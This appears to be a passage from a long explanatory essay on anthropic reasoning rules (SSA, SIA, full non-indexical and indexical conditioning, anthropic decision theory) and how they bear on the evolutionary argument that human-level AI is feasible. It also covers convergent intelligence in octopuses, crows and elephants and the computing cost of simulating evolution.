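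Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but he doubts that they should. He compares the theories to the promises of a stranger who asks for one dollar and says he will return ten tomorrow. Most people would refuse, and they would still refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so they must think that larger promises are less likely to come true. Perhaps theories that describe larger universes should likewise start with lower probabilities.

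Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists have no such preference for small universes. Scientists value simple theories, and a simple theory can describe an enormous universe. In Bostrom and Ćirković's second version of the story, the universe is the same size on both theories, but observers are a trillion times denser on one. Civilisations are so far apart on both that nobody could expect to see another. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against the physicists' one thousand that the denser theory is true, and loses when an experiment favours the other theory. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher started at a trillion to one in favour of the denser theory, so he still thinks it a million times as probable as the other and takes the same bet again.

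This second version closely resembles the choice between easy and hard evolution, which also differ in how densely observers fill the same universe. Anyone who dismisses Hard Intelligence because of SIA is therefore reasoning just as the philosopher does. Olum's preference for small universes doesn't solve this problem, because the universe is the same size under both theories. A prior that penalised theories in proportion to their number of observers would solve it, but only by cancelling SIA completely, which would remove the reason for dismissing Hard Intelligence.

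*The unpresumptuous philosopher* replies that a follower of SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose two theories agree about Earth and differ only in how many observers live on distant planets that we know are unlike ours. If one theory has a trillion times as many observers as the other, and they all belong to our reference class, SSA favours the less populated theory by about a trillion to one. A follower of SSA could therefore also tell the physicists to skip their experiment. Under SIA, the two theories would remain equally probable, because both predict the same number of people with our evidence.

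This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer SSA, though it doesn't make the philosopher's confidence any more believable. The story is also slightly unfair because it stipulates that the philosopher loses, which is extraordinarily unlikely under SIA. His losses are therefore not evidence that SIA fails in practice.

Ćirković considers SIA an *ad hoc* device that people adopted mainly to escape the Doomsday argument, but Olum's comparison with the volunteers gives another reason to accept it. Ćirković also argues that if we count only the observers within our cosmic horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, SIA would favour a universe without such a horizon, since there would be more observers to count. Astronomers now believe that our universe has one. But SIA does not require us to ignore observers beyond the horizon, so its supporters can reject that restriction.

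### Infinitely many observers

Shulman and Bostrom draw attention to a still more extreme consequence. If we give any probability above zero, however small, to a universe with infinitely many people like us, SIA makes it certain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues declined to adopt SIA partly for this reason. They also cite the theory that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies of itself "on other planes". Hardly anyone would take it seriously, but under SIA its enormous population could outweigh almost any initial doubt. They warn that SIA would undermine any scientific result that pointed to fewer observers. (Brewer and colleagues, whose full indexical conditioning is another rule for such cases, include a sampling step to avoid inflating the population of the universe.)

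Expected-utility theory, which ranks choices by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, has a similar problem. If someone can always promise a benefit large enough to outweigh its improbability, the theory can rank a wild promise above a sensible choice. Most people keep the theory anyway, so a supporter of SIA might reasonably treat such cases as an unsolved problem rather than a refutation. But the comparison doesn't provide a rule for when to stop trusting large numbers, and the case for easy evolution relies on a very large number.

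The factor of $10^{1000}$ itself may also not hold if the universe is infinite. There would then normally be infinitely many people like us whether intelligence evolves on most living planets or on only 1 in $10^{1000}$, so we could not get the factor by comparing the two totals. Comparing the number of people like us in a typical large region of space would restore it, but this needs an additional rule for measuring populations, and cosmologists have not agreed on one.

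SSA has the same problem. If both the reference class and the number of people with our evidence are infinite, the fraction $n/r$ has no definite value. SSA can also lead to excessive certainty in the other direction, because it would rule out an infinite reference class if we knew that only a finite number of people had our evidence.

### What this means for the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument for AI. Under SIA, the premise that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve has strong support. Under SSA, they find the evidence mixed, with "perhaps moderate support" for the premise. The timing of evolution on Earth counts against dozens of hard steps, and the intelligence of animals such as octopuses counts against some particular obstacles, but the late appearance of humans counts against intelligence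 being very easy to evolve.

Whether the support under SSA is moderate depends on why someone thought intelligence might be hard to evolve. Suppose a person gives Hard Intelligence a 30% chance, with 20% for a long series of difficult steps and 10% for a single fluke. If the dates ruled out the long series and did not affect the other possibilities, the probability of Hard Intelligence would fall to $0.10/0.80$, or 12.5%. Someone whose whole 30% was on a single fluke would have no reason to change it. Shulman similarly says in his slides that under SSA the evidence is never extreme and the answer depends on one's starting probabilities, while the case from SIA is "almost an a priori argument".

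Neither rule deserves complete confidence. One simple way to allow for this is to average the probabilities they give, weighted by confidence in each rule. If Hard Intelligence has a 50% chance under SSA and a 1 in $10^{1000}$ chance under SIA, someone who is 90% confident in SIA and 10% confident in SSA would give it a 5% chance. Nearly all of that 5% comes from SSA, so new evidence about how intelligence evolved could still change the estimate, even for someone who thinks SIA is probably right.

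## Rules that condition on all one's evidence, and rules for decisions

SSA and SIA both start from only the fact that you are an observer. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects that people know far more about themselves and that sound reasoning uses all of it. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists. The rule is "non-indexical" because it leaves out the fact that this person is you.

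### Someone with your memories

Suppose an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely, and puts them in separate rooms to toss a coin three times. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody getting this sequence, it becomes about seven times as probable that there are 20 subjects as that there is one. Neal thinks this is wrong, because the sequence you got should not affect your view of how many others there are.

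He adds everything else you remember, including your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance $\epsilon$ that a given subject matches all of this and also got your sequence is minute. With $n$ subjects, the chance that at least one matches is

$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n \approx n\epsilon.$$

The hypothesis that there are twenty subjects is now 20 times as probable as the hypothesis that there is one, whatever the coins showed. SIA gives the same answer, because both rules weight a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people who might have been you.

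FNC needs no reference class because beings who could not have had your memories do not affect the calculation. Neal's example is the far-fetched theory that bacteria are intelligent. Earth has about $10^{21}$ times as many bacteria as humans, so under SSA, with all intelligent beings in the class, the fact that you are human would lower the theory's odds by that factor. Under FNC, that fact does not change the odds, because no bacterium has your memories.

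Neal also defends the result with a case that involves no exotic physics. A sailor with a partner in each of two ports tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of them or with both. If he decides on one, the mother will be the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he had another. Your mother can reason that she was certain to have his child if he wanted two but had only a 50% chance if he wanted one, so the probability that he had two is 2/3. You know everything she knows, so it would be odd to disagree with her. FNC and SIA both give 2/3, whereas SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is the sailor's children. However, the mother was alive before the toss and might have remained childless, and a planet's inhabitants have no counterpart to her.

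FNC matches SIA only when people's memories differ. Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, considers a coin that creates one person on heads and 99 on tails, all with identical experiences at first. Someone with those experiences exists either way, so under FNC the probability of tails is 50%. Each person then watches their own series of random coin tosses. Under FNC, the probability that the original coin landed tails rises to 67% after one toss and about 99% after ten, whatever the tosses show. Everyone could have predicted this rise, so it is hard to see how the tosses could be evidence about the original coin. The problem doesn't arise in practice, because real people's memories differ enough, but it is a reason to doubt that FNC is the fundamental rule.

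### When every set of memories exists somewhere

Duplicates become likely again if the universe is large enough. Neal estimates the required size from the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. If each neuron stores one bit of memory, there are about $10^{30,000,000,000}$ possible sets of memories, and there must be nearly that many observers before anyone else is likely to share yours.

If Hard Intelligence is true, a universe needs only about $10^{1000}$ planets with life for anyone to exist. Duplicates would still be extremely improbable in a universe of that size, so FNC favours Non-hard Intelligence by the same enormous factor as SIA. In a universe far larger than Neal's threshold, someone with your memories almost certainly exists whether intelligence evolves easily or hardly ever, so FNC no longer favours either hypothesis.

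It also stops working for ordinary evidence. For each possible telescope reading, including the faulty ones, someone in such a universe remembers it, so the fact that someone remembers a particular reading is no evidence about the sky. Neal's interim answer is to ignore universes this large. He doubts that the difference between a vast but finite universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own neighbourhood.

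This is a major concession, because FNC, like SIA, favours the universes he ignores. Someone who initially gave an infinite universe a one-in-a-trillion chance would end up nearly sure that the universe is infinite, and their odds on Hard Intelligence would not change. FNC therefore supports easy evolution only for people who rule out the largest universes in advance, and many cosmologists take such universes seriously.

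### Adding a random draw

Brewer and colleagues use full indexical conditioning (FIC), which keeps Neal's condition that someone with your memories exists and adds that you are the observer drawn from the population. Neal had mentioned this rule but rejected it because it seemed to require each person to have a unique essence beyond their memories. Brewer and colleagues reply that the draw need not be a real event and only expresses the fact that nobody could have predicted which observer would be doing the reasoning.

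The difference is clearer if we imagine a program that simulates a universe. Under FIC, it is as if the program picks one of the simulated observers at random and prints its memories, or reports that there were no observers. You get one printout whether the simulation contained one observer or a trillion, so the printout is hardly evidence of a large population. Under FNC, it is as if you choose the memories first and then search the whole simulation for an observer who has them. The search is more likely to succeed if there are more observers.

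For the abundance of observers, the calculation has four steps. Brewer and colleagues call the reasoner Alice.

1. The universe has $N$ sites where life could begin. Life begins at a given site with probability $\theta$, and produces observers with probability $\phi$ if it does. With $\epsilon$ for the tiny chance of matching Alice's memories, the chance that she exists somewhere is about $N\theta\phi\epsilon$. This is the existence term, and FNC uses nothing else.
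2. If the universe contains $M$ observers, the chance that Alice is the one drawn is $1/M$. This is the sampling term.
3. For a known $M$, the chance that one of the observers is Alice is about $\epsilon M$. Multiplying by $1/M$ leaves $\epsilon$, provided there is at least one observer. The size of the population has cancelled out.
4. Since $M$ is unknown, Alice averages over its possible values. The result is $\epsilon$ times the chance that there is at least one observer anywhere.

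The factor $\epsilon$ is the same for every hypothesis, so the likelihood is proportional to

$$1-(1-\theta\phi)^N.$$

With $10^{24}$ sites, this probability is practically 1 whether observers arise at 1 site in 10 or 1 in $10^{20}$. It falls to 0.63 at 1 in $10^{24}$ and to one in a million at 1 in $10^{30}$. Under FIC, the evidence therefore counts only against rates so low that there would probably be no observers at all. SSA gives the same result when the reference class contains only such observers.

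The same priors lead to very different conclusions under the two rules. Brewer and colleagues give $\theta$ and $\phi$ independent log-uniform priors, which are proportional to $1/\theta$ and $1/\phi$. The FNC likelihood is proportional to $\theta\phi$, which cancels the priors exactly and makes all values of $\theta$ from almost 0 to 1 equally probable. Alice is then 99.9% sure that life arises at more than one site in a thousand, and equally sure that more than one living site in a thousand produces observers. She could conclude this without ever having seen the sky. Under FIC, with $10^{24}$ sites and priors that extend down to $10^{-24}$, the probability that life arises at more than one site in a thousand rises only from 12.5% to about 23%.

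Brewer and colleagues reject the 99.9% as another case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Neal's own estimates are more moderate, because he also counts the fact that nobody on Earth has noticed another civilisation. Let $p$ be the chance that Earth produces someone with your memories if nobody interferes, and suppose that civilisations elsewhere become more common in proportion to $p$. Let $fpV$ be the number of them we should expect to have interfered by now, where $f$ reflects how readily civilisations spread and $V$ how many opportunities there have been. The likelihood is then

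$$p\,e^{-fpV},$$

which is greatest when $fpV=1$. FNC thus favours a universe in which we should expect about one civilisation to have reached us, and in which there is a 37% chance that none has.

In one of Neal's examples, a single factor such as the chance that multicellular life evolves has a prior average of 11.1%. Counting your existence raises this to 13.7% if civilisations never interfere, and leaves it at 11.1% if they have had ample opportunity to. The changes are small partly because his prior keeps $p$ within a range of about 100,000 to 1. Someone whose prior included chances like 1 in $10^{1000}$ would find FNC far more decisive.

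### Whether the reference class matters

FIC's random draw brings back the question of whom to draw from. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough. Suppose Alice is Welsh and wants to know what fraction of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh. If the class is the United Kingdom, the likelihood is that fraction. If the class is the whole world, it is

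$$\frac{\text{Wales}}{\text{World}} = \frac{\text{Wales}}{\text{UK}} \times \frac{\text{UK}}{\text{World}}.$$

The extra factor concerns a separate question, and it does not change Alice's answer to the first if her prior beliefs about the two fractions are independent. Brewer and colleagues accept that a class can be too small. If Alice is the only member of the class, the sampling term disappears and FIC becomes FNC.

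But a class can also be too large, because the extra factor may depend on the very thing Alice wants to know. Suppose we add $B$ beings whose number is the same on every hypothesis. The chance of drawing Alice falls from $1/M$ to $1/(M+B)$, and for a known $M$ the likelihood is proportional to

$$\frac{M}{M+B}.$$

If $B$ is tiny, this is about 1, as before. If $B$ is far larger than $M$, it is about $M/B$, which grows in proportion to the number of observers. FIC is again equivalent to FNC.

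The same thing happens in Brewer and colleagues' own model if we let every living thing into the class. Suppose each planet with life has about the same number of organisms, and that these vastly outnumber any people. The people's expected share of the class is then proportional to $\phi$, and the likelihood becomes proportional to

$$\phi\left(1-(1-\theta)^N\right).$$

Alice still learns little about how often life begins. But merely adding bacteria to her reference class, with the same log-uniform prior, makes her 99.9% sure that more than one in a thousand planets with life produce people like her.

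Brewer and colleagues deliberately leave their class of "conscious observers" vague, and write that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs or ants are conscious. That may be true when the question is how often life begins. But the evolutionary argument for AI depends on how often human-level intelligence evolves, and if creatures like ants live on most planets with life, we can't reason about that without knowing whether such creatures are conscious.

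Neal had found a similar problem with SSA. He imagines beings made of plasma that live in the atmosphere of every star, and two equally plausible theories about planets like Earth. On the first theory, such planets form around all stars, and on the second, around only 1%. When the beings in our Sun discover humans, they should judge the first theory to be 100 times as probable as the second. Humans who meet them have the same evidence, so Neal thinks the two groups should agree, and under FNC they do. Under SSA they are sure to agree only if both groups are in the same reference class, and their answer then depends on how many plasma beings there are. The odds are even if there are very few, and 100 to 1 in favor of the first theory if they vastly outnumber people, although their number seems irrelevant to how planets form.

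A supporter of SSA can answer that the plasma beings don't exist. Our presence would be informative to them because they could have found the Sun's planets uninhabited, but without them, nobody could have done so. The example is better evidence that SSA is unstable than that FNC is right.

### Bets on a coin

Since the rules disagree so badly, another approach is to ask what people should do. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) sets out anthropic decision theory, in which agents don't need a probability of being any particular observer. They decide using the ordinary probabilities of events, their own goals, and the fact that identical people facing identical choices will choose alike.

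Suppose a fair coin creates one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. Each can pay $x$ pounds for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings reasons that a decision to buy means one losing ticket on heads and two winning tickets on tails. The expected gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac{3}{2}x,$$

so the ticket is worth buying for anything under about 67p. Someone who cares about the average winnings per person gets

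$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-x)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)=\tfrac{1}{2}-x,$$

and should pay no more than 50p. These are the prices we would expect from people who considered only their own ticket and followed SIA and SSA respectively, since SIA makes tails 2/3 probable and SSA makes it 1/2. Yet the coin has a probability of 1/2 in both calculations.

Armstrong finds that a selfish person who cares only about one particular body should pay up to 67p, but one who identifies with whoever has the same mind on heads should stop at 50p. The limit also changes if a person averages welfare over a wider population. Including ten bystanders who exist either way raises it from 50p to about 65p, and adding more brings it closer to 67p. Outsiders cause the same shift in FIC and SSA, but here it comes from a choice about whose welfare counts.

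The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a civilisation can prepare for human-level AI by giving up $c$ units of value, and that preparing gains it 1 unit if such AI is feasible and nothing otherwise. Before treating its own existence as evidence, it puts the chance that AI is feasible at 50%. Suppose also that if AI is feasible, intelligence evolves more easily, so that 1,000 times as many civilisations face the same choice. Civilisations that care about the total value across all civilisations should prepare if $c$ is below 0.999, but those that care about the average should prepare only if $c$ is below 0.5.

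This advice about what to do does not settle what to believe about AI, because people can make the same bet for different reasons. In evidential decision theory, agents treat their own choice as evidence of what others like them will choose, whereas in causal decision theory they count only what their choice causes. A follower of SSA who cares about the total and reasons evidentially will pay 67p, and so will a follower of SIA who reasons causally. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) discusses a version in which one woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with her memory of the first waking erased. Betting arguments in that version generally favour the SIA answer, but supporters of the SSA answer can sometimes resist them by adopting evidential decision theory.

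*Anthropics and Fermi* goes further, arguing that there is no well-defined probability of intelligent life in the universe. It proposes scoring every observer's estimate for accuracy. Maximising the total score gives estimates like SIA's, and maximising the average gives estimates like SSA's. A commenter objects that someone could spend a day betting as if a fair coin landed heads 99% of the time, and would still see it land heads about half the time. The author replies that a bad prior would spoil decisions as much as it would probabilities.

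The commenter's point still applies to AI, because a forecaster's preference for totals or averages will not affect whether engineers succeed. Anthropic decision theory also requires a prior probability that intelligence is easy to produce, and it provides no way to find it.

### Four rules and three pieces of evidence

This comparison of the rules uses two hypotheses about a single step that leads to intelligence on planets with a window of 5.5 billion years. Under the easy hypothesis, the step's expected time equals the window, so 63% of planets with life complete it. Under the hard hypothesis, the expected time is $10^{20}$ times as long. Under both hypotheses, the universe has $10^{24}$ planets with life, which is enough for observers to exist.

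The evidence is that we exist, that we arose 4.5 billion years into the window, and that some trait evolved twice on Earth. For illustration, we assume the trait is ten times as likely to have evolved twice under the easy hypothesis as under the hard one. Each figure is the probability of a piece of evidence under the easy hypothesis divided by its probability under the hard one, given the evidence to its left. Multiplying the figures in a row therefore gives the ratio for all the evidence in that row.

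| Rule | We exist | We arose late | A trait evolved twice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of human-level observers | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| SIA | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7 | 10 | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| FNC, duplicate memories very unlikely | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7 | 10 | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| FNC, every set of memories exists | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FIC, class of human-level observers | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
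| FIC, class of all living things | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.7 | 10 | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |

Except when every set of memories exists, the rules disagree only about the first column. SIA differs from SSA here only in also counting the number of observers, so the date of our arrival and the traits of other animals have the same effect under both. A factor of ten would make little difference to someone who follows SIA, but it could change the mind of someone who follows SSA, or FIC with a narrow class.

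## What the repeated evolution of animal intelligence shows

The factor of ten in that comparison was only an illustration. The real figure depends on which abilities evolved more than once and how independent those cases were of each other.

### Why a second lineage counts

All observers belong to a lineage that evolved whatever intelligence requires. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, this selection effect doesn't mean observers must find the same abilities in other lineages. People could have existed on a planet where no mollusc was smarter than a clam. Octopuses' ability to solve puzzles is therefore evidence about how easily puzzle-solving evolves, just as bats' sonar is evidence about how easily sonar evolves.

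Snyder-Beattie and colleagues measure the strength of such evidence by the chance of a repeat, $1-e^{-\tau/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the step's expected time and $\tau$ is the time available. Humans and octopuses have evolved separately for a little over half a billion years, so $\tau$ is about 0.5 billion years. If the step's expected time is 1 billion years, the chance is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. If it is 1,000 billion years, the chance is $1-e^{-0.0005}$, or 0.05%. A second occurrence is almost 800 times as probable with the shorter expected time. When $\beta$ is very large, the chance is close to $\tau/\beta$, which keeps shrinking towards zero as $\beta$ grows, whereas the likelihood of a single date levels off.

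If a step became possible 0.56 billion years ago and our ancestors completed it only recently, with another billion habitable years to come, there is about a 74% chance that it normally takes more than 100 billion years. This assumes SSA and the log-uniform prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used. If a second lineage also completed the step within half a billion years, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Their own example of a repeated step is multicellular life, which biologists think arose independently more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically rare once suitable single cells exist.

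The formula assumes that both lineages took the same step, that they took it at the same rate, and that neither inherited a lucky advantage from their common ancestor. All three assumptions are open to dispute for animal intelligence.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on three groups of animals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) adds examples of the octopus's feats.

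| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Reported abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, unscrewing jar lids, escaping from tanks, carrying shells as shields |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools from sticks and leaves, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals that might steal hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, empathy, passing the mirror test |

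The ancestor we share with octopuses and earthworms was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved a central nervous system that is heavier, for their body size, than that of fish or reptiles. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025), parrots and members of the crow family match the cognitive abilities of chimpanzees, although their brains weigh only 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. Elephants also seem comparable to great apes, but the ancestor they share with us was already a mammal, so they provide evidence about only the last part of the evolution of intelligence.

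In none of these cases did intelligence evolve independently all the way from a worm's level to an ape's. Octopuses started from a wormlike ancestor, but the comparisons with apes concern birds and elephants. Crows reach the level of apes, but they and humans both descend from a lizardlike animal that already had a vertebrate brain. A lucky change in early vertebrates could have helped both crows and apes but not octopuses. The strength of the evidence from crows therefore depends on how much of their intelligence they inherited from that shared ancestor.

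### What birds inherited

Mammals reason with the help of the neocortex, an outer sheet of neurons in six layers. Birds have no neocortex, and a century ago anatomists thought much of their behaviour was reflex. According to Quanta Magazine, this view changed in the 1960s, when Harvey Karten mapped a part of the bird forebrain called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Its circuits resembled those of the neocortex, so he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded the opposite, because he found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a region of the forebrain that all vertebrates have.

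Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the dispute using methods that show which genes individual cells use. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chickens, mice and geckos. All three have sensory circuits in which one group of neurons receives signals from deeper in the brain, another combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers injected embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, and later looked at where the marked cells had ended up.

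In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive incoming signals form first, whereas in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. Their excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, use different combinations of genes, but their inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, are very similar.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that similar circuits probably evolved separately. This assumes that embryos keep building an inherited circuit in the same way. The cerebellum supports the assumption, since it forms in the same order across several species. But the researchers accept that they can't definitively rule out a common origin, because the circuit could have stayed the same while the way embryos built it changed. Geckos add to the doubt. They have one circuit that forms like the mouse's and another that forms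 like the chick's, so the common ancestor may have had both.

The other two studies found more signs of inheritance. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) catalogued the cell types of chickens, mice and reptiles. They also found that birds share most inhibitory neurons with the other animals, while many excitatory neurons have diverged. However, excitatory neurons in one bird region, the mesopallium, resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex. In Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025), Zaremba says that these probably have a common origin. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) found the same resemblance in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, using deep-learning models trained on enhancers, the stretches of DNA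 that help determine which genes a type of cell uses.

The inherited part may not be minor. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* (2026) describes an area of the mesopallium that helps birds recognise objects and learn complex categories. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) explains that anatomists have not agreed on how the regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, and Puelles's argument depends on that correspondence. The experts Quanta Magazine interviewed drew different conclusions from the same results. Maria Tosches thought Puelles was right, Onur Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's view, and Fernando García-Moreno, whose team compared the chickens, mice and geckos, said both were right.

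Even if birds inherited these circuits, having them isn't enough for crow-level cognition, since geckos have them as well. They are also sensory circuits, and thinking needs more than those. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that complex cognition in birds may require and that evolved convergently:

- large numbers of neurons in association areas, which combine information from different sources
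- a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine to the association areas
- patterns of activity that support working memory

Birds seem to achieve intelligence without much of the mammalian brain's layout. *Conscious birds* (2025) reports that they have cortex-like layers and columns, but only in the sensory areas. Most likely, crows and apes inherited some of the parts from a common ancestor and separately evolved much of what makes them clever. That is good evidence that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a lizardlike brain to a crow's.

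### What a lucky ancestor could hide

All of these animals have neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. The animals' common ancestor, a worm, may also have had less visible advantages. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but their eyes all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the worm already had. Some similarly obscure feature of its nervous system might have made large brains possible hundreds of millions of years later.

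Even if that feature evolved on only one in $10^{20}$ planets with such worms, observers would live on those planets and find clever molluscs and birds around them, as we do. Adding dolphins and parrots to the list would not change this, because they descend from the same worm. The second-occurrence formula limits only how hard the later steps were for animals that started with this ancestor's advantages.

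Animals that evolved on the same planet also share its luck. If the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs cleared the way for intelligent birds and mammals, then crows, elephants and people all benefited from the same accident. Shulman and Bostrom think lucky geology or a lucky history of impacts is unlikely to correspond to a problem that AI designers would face. They are less sure about neurons, because computer models that predict the behaviour of single neurons well might still leave out something subtle that matters.

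They also warn that animal brains may work in ways that evolution can't extend to the human level. They compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't carry over easily to other tasks. Crows are less specialised than chess programs, since they use the same brain to make tools, hide food and deceive rivals. Still, nobody knows whether a crow with a much larger brain could do science.

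### From crow-level cognition to people

Starting from an ancestor like ours, evolving from a simple nervous system to crow-level cognition looks fairly easy. The animal cases don't show how hard it was to evolve that ancestor, or to get from crow-level cognition to human intelligence. Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence also evolves easily, it takes a hard step from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible brain.

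Someone might give Hard Intelligence a 30% chance, split equally between a barrier before that ancestor, one between that ancestor and crow-level cognition, and one after crow-level cognition. Ruling out the middle barrier would lower the chance of Hard Intelligence to about 22%.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr took this as a sign that such intelligence is very improbable, since only one of some 50 billion species on Earth had evolved it. Carl Sagan replied that many routes to intelligence, each unlikely, could together make it likely. Mayr's figure also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of those species were bacteria, plants or insects with no realistic chance of evolving human-level intelligence.

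A fairer test would count only the time since animals became as clever as crows. If that was 50 million years ago, and going from there to human-level intelligence takes 500 million years on average, the chance that no second species would have done it by now is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. The first species to reach that level may also prevent a second, as humans may have done by taking over the niche for advanced toolmakers. And if another species had reached it before us, we might not be here, so observers should usually expect to find no other species as intelligent as they are on their own planet.

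Mills and colleagues question whether human intelligence is distinctive enough to need a special explanation. Crows use tools, wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, and other species pass learned behaviour from one generation to the next. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals, and suggest that most differences between humans and other animals are of degree. Human-like intelligence may even have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. Researchers dispute whether modern humans drove one of these relatives, the Neanderthals, to extinction. Neanderthals would be weak evidence that such intelligence evolved more than once, because they and modern humans could have inherited most of their intelligence from a recent common ancestor.

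The case for a difference in kind rests mainly on language. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky, who hold that human language depends on an operation called merge. Merge joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined with other items, so people can build phrases inside phrases without limit. On this view, no other animal's communication works this way. If merge required a particular combination of $N$ genetic variants, each useless without the rest, the chance of getting that combination would fall roughly as $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a billion for thirty variants. But if a partial grammar was already useful, language could have evolved gradually by natural selection, as the eye did, and Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue that language did evolve by selection.

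Whether human intelligence differs from that of other animals in degree or in kind doesn't determine how hard it was to evolve. An ability with no precursors might need only one small genetic change, while an ordinary but larger brain might rarely evolve because it needs so much food and parental care. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the intermediate stages helped animals survive and reproduce. Nobody can check this directly for language, because our extinct relatives left bones and tools but no record of their grammar. The dates allow for one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and language could have been that step.

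## From the difficulty of evolving intelligence to the difficulty of building it

Even if evolution needed no extraordinary luck to produce people, engineers would still have to find a way to build a machine with similar abilities. The most literal way would be to run evolution again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing that would take.

### The cost of running evolution again

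Engineers could skip the origin of life and most of the evolution that followed. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with the first nervous systems, which evolved less than a billion years ago. That leaves far fewer organisms to consider, because the world has about $5 \times 10^{30}$ bacteria and similar cells but only $10^{19}$ insects.

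To find out how clever a simulated animal is, the computer has to let its brain develop, learn and act, so the cost depends mainly on the number of neurons. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly (100,000, which is generous), there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons in the world. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals. Simulating $10^{25}$ neurons over a billion years, and finishing within one year, means running a billion times faster than life. If one neuron takes $c$ operations per second, the computer must perform

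$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c$$

operations per second. The value of $c$ depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (operations per second) | Operations in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1–10 | $10^{34}$–$10^{35}$ | $10^{41}$–$10^{42}$ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ | $10^{44}$ |
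| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ | $10^{47}$ |
| The same, with the neuron divided into many parts | 1–10 billion | $10^{43}$–$10^{44}$ | $10^{50}$–$10^{51}$ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, or roughly $10^{38}$ to $10^{51}$ operations in total. The bottom of that range is a thousand times lower than their own estimates of the computation needed per neuron imply. Either way, this much computation was far out of reach in 2012, when the fastest supercomputer performed $10^{16}$ operations per second. Computers were then improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century of the same progress would have brought them to about $10^{31}$ operations per second.

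The estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. If intelligence could evolve only in a world simulated down to its microscopic physics, the simulation would need far more computing power than we could obtain. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

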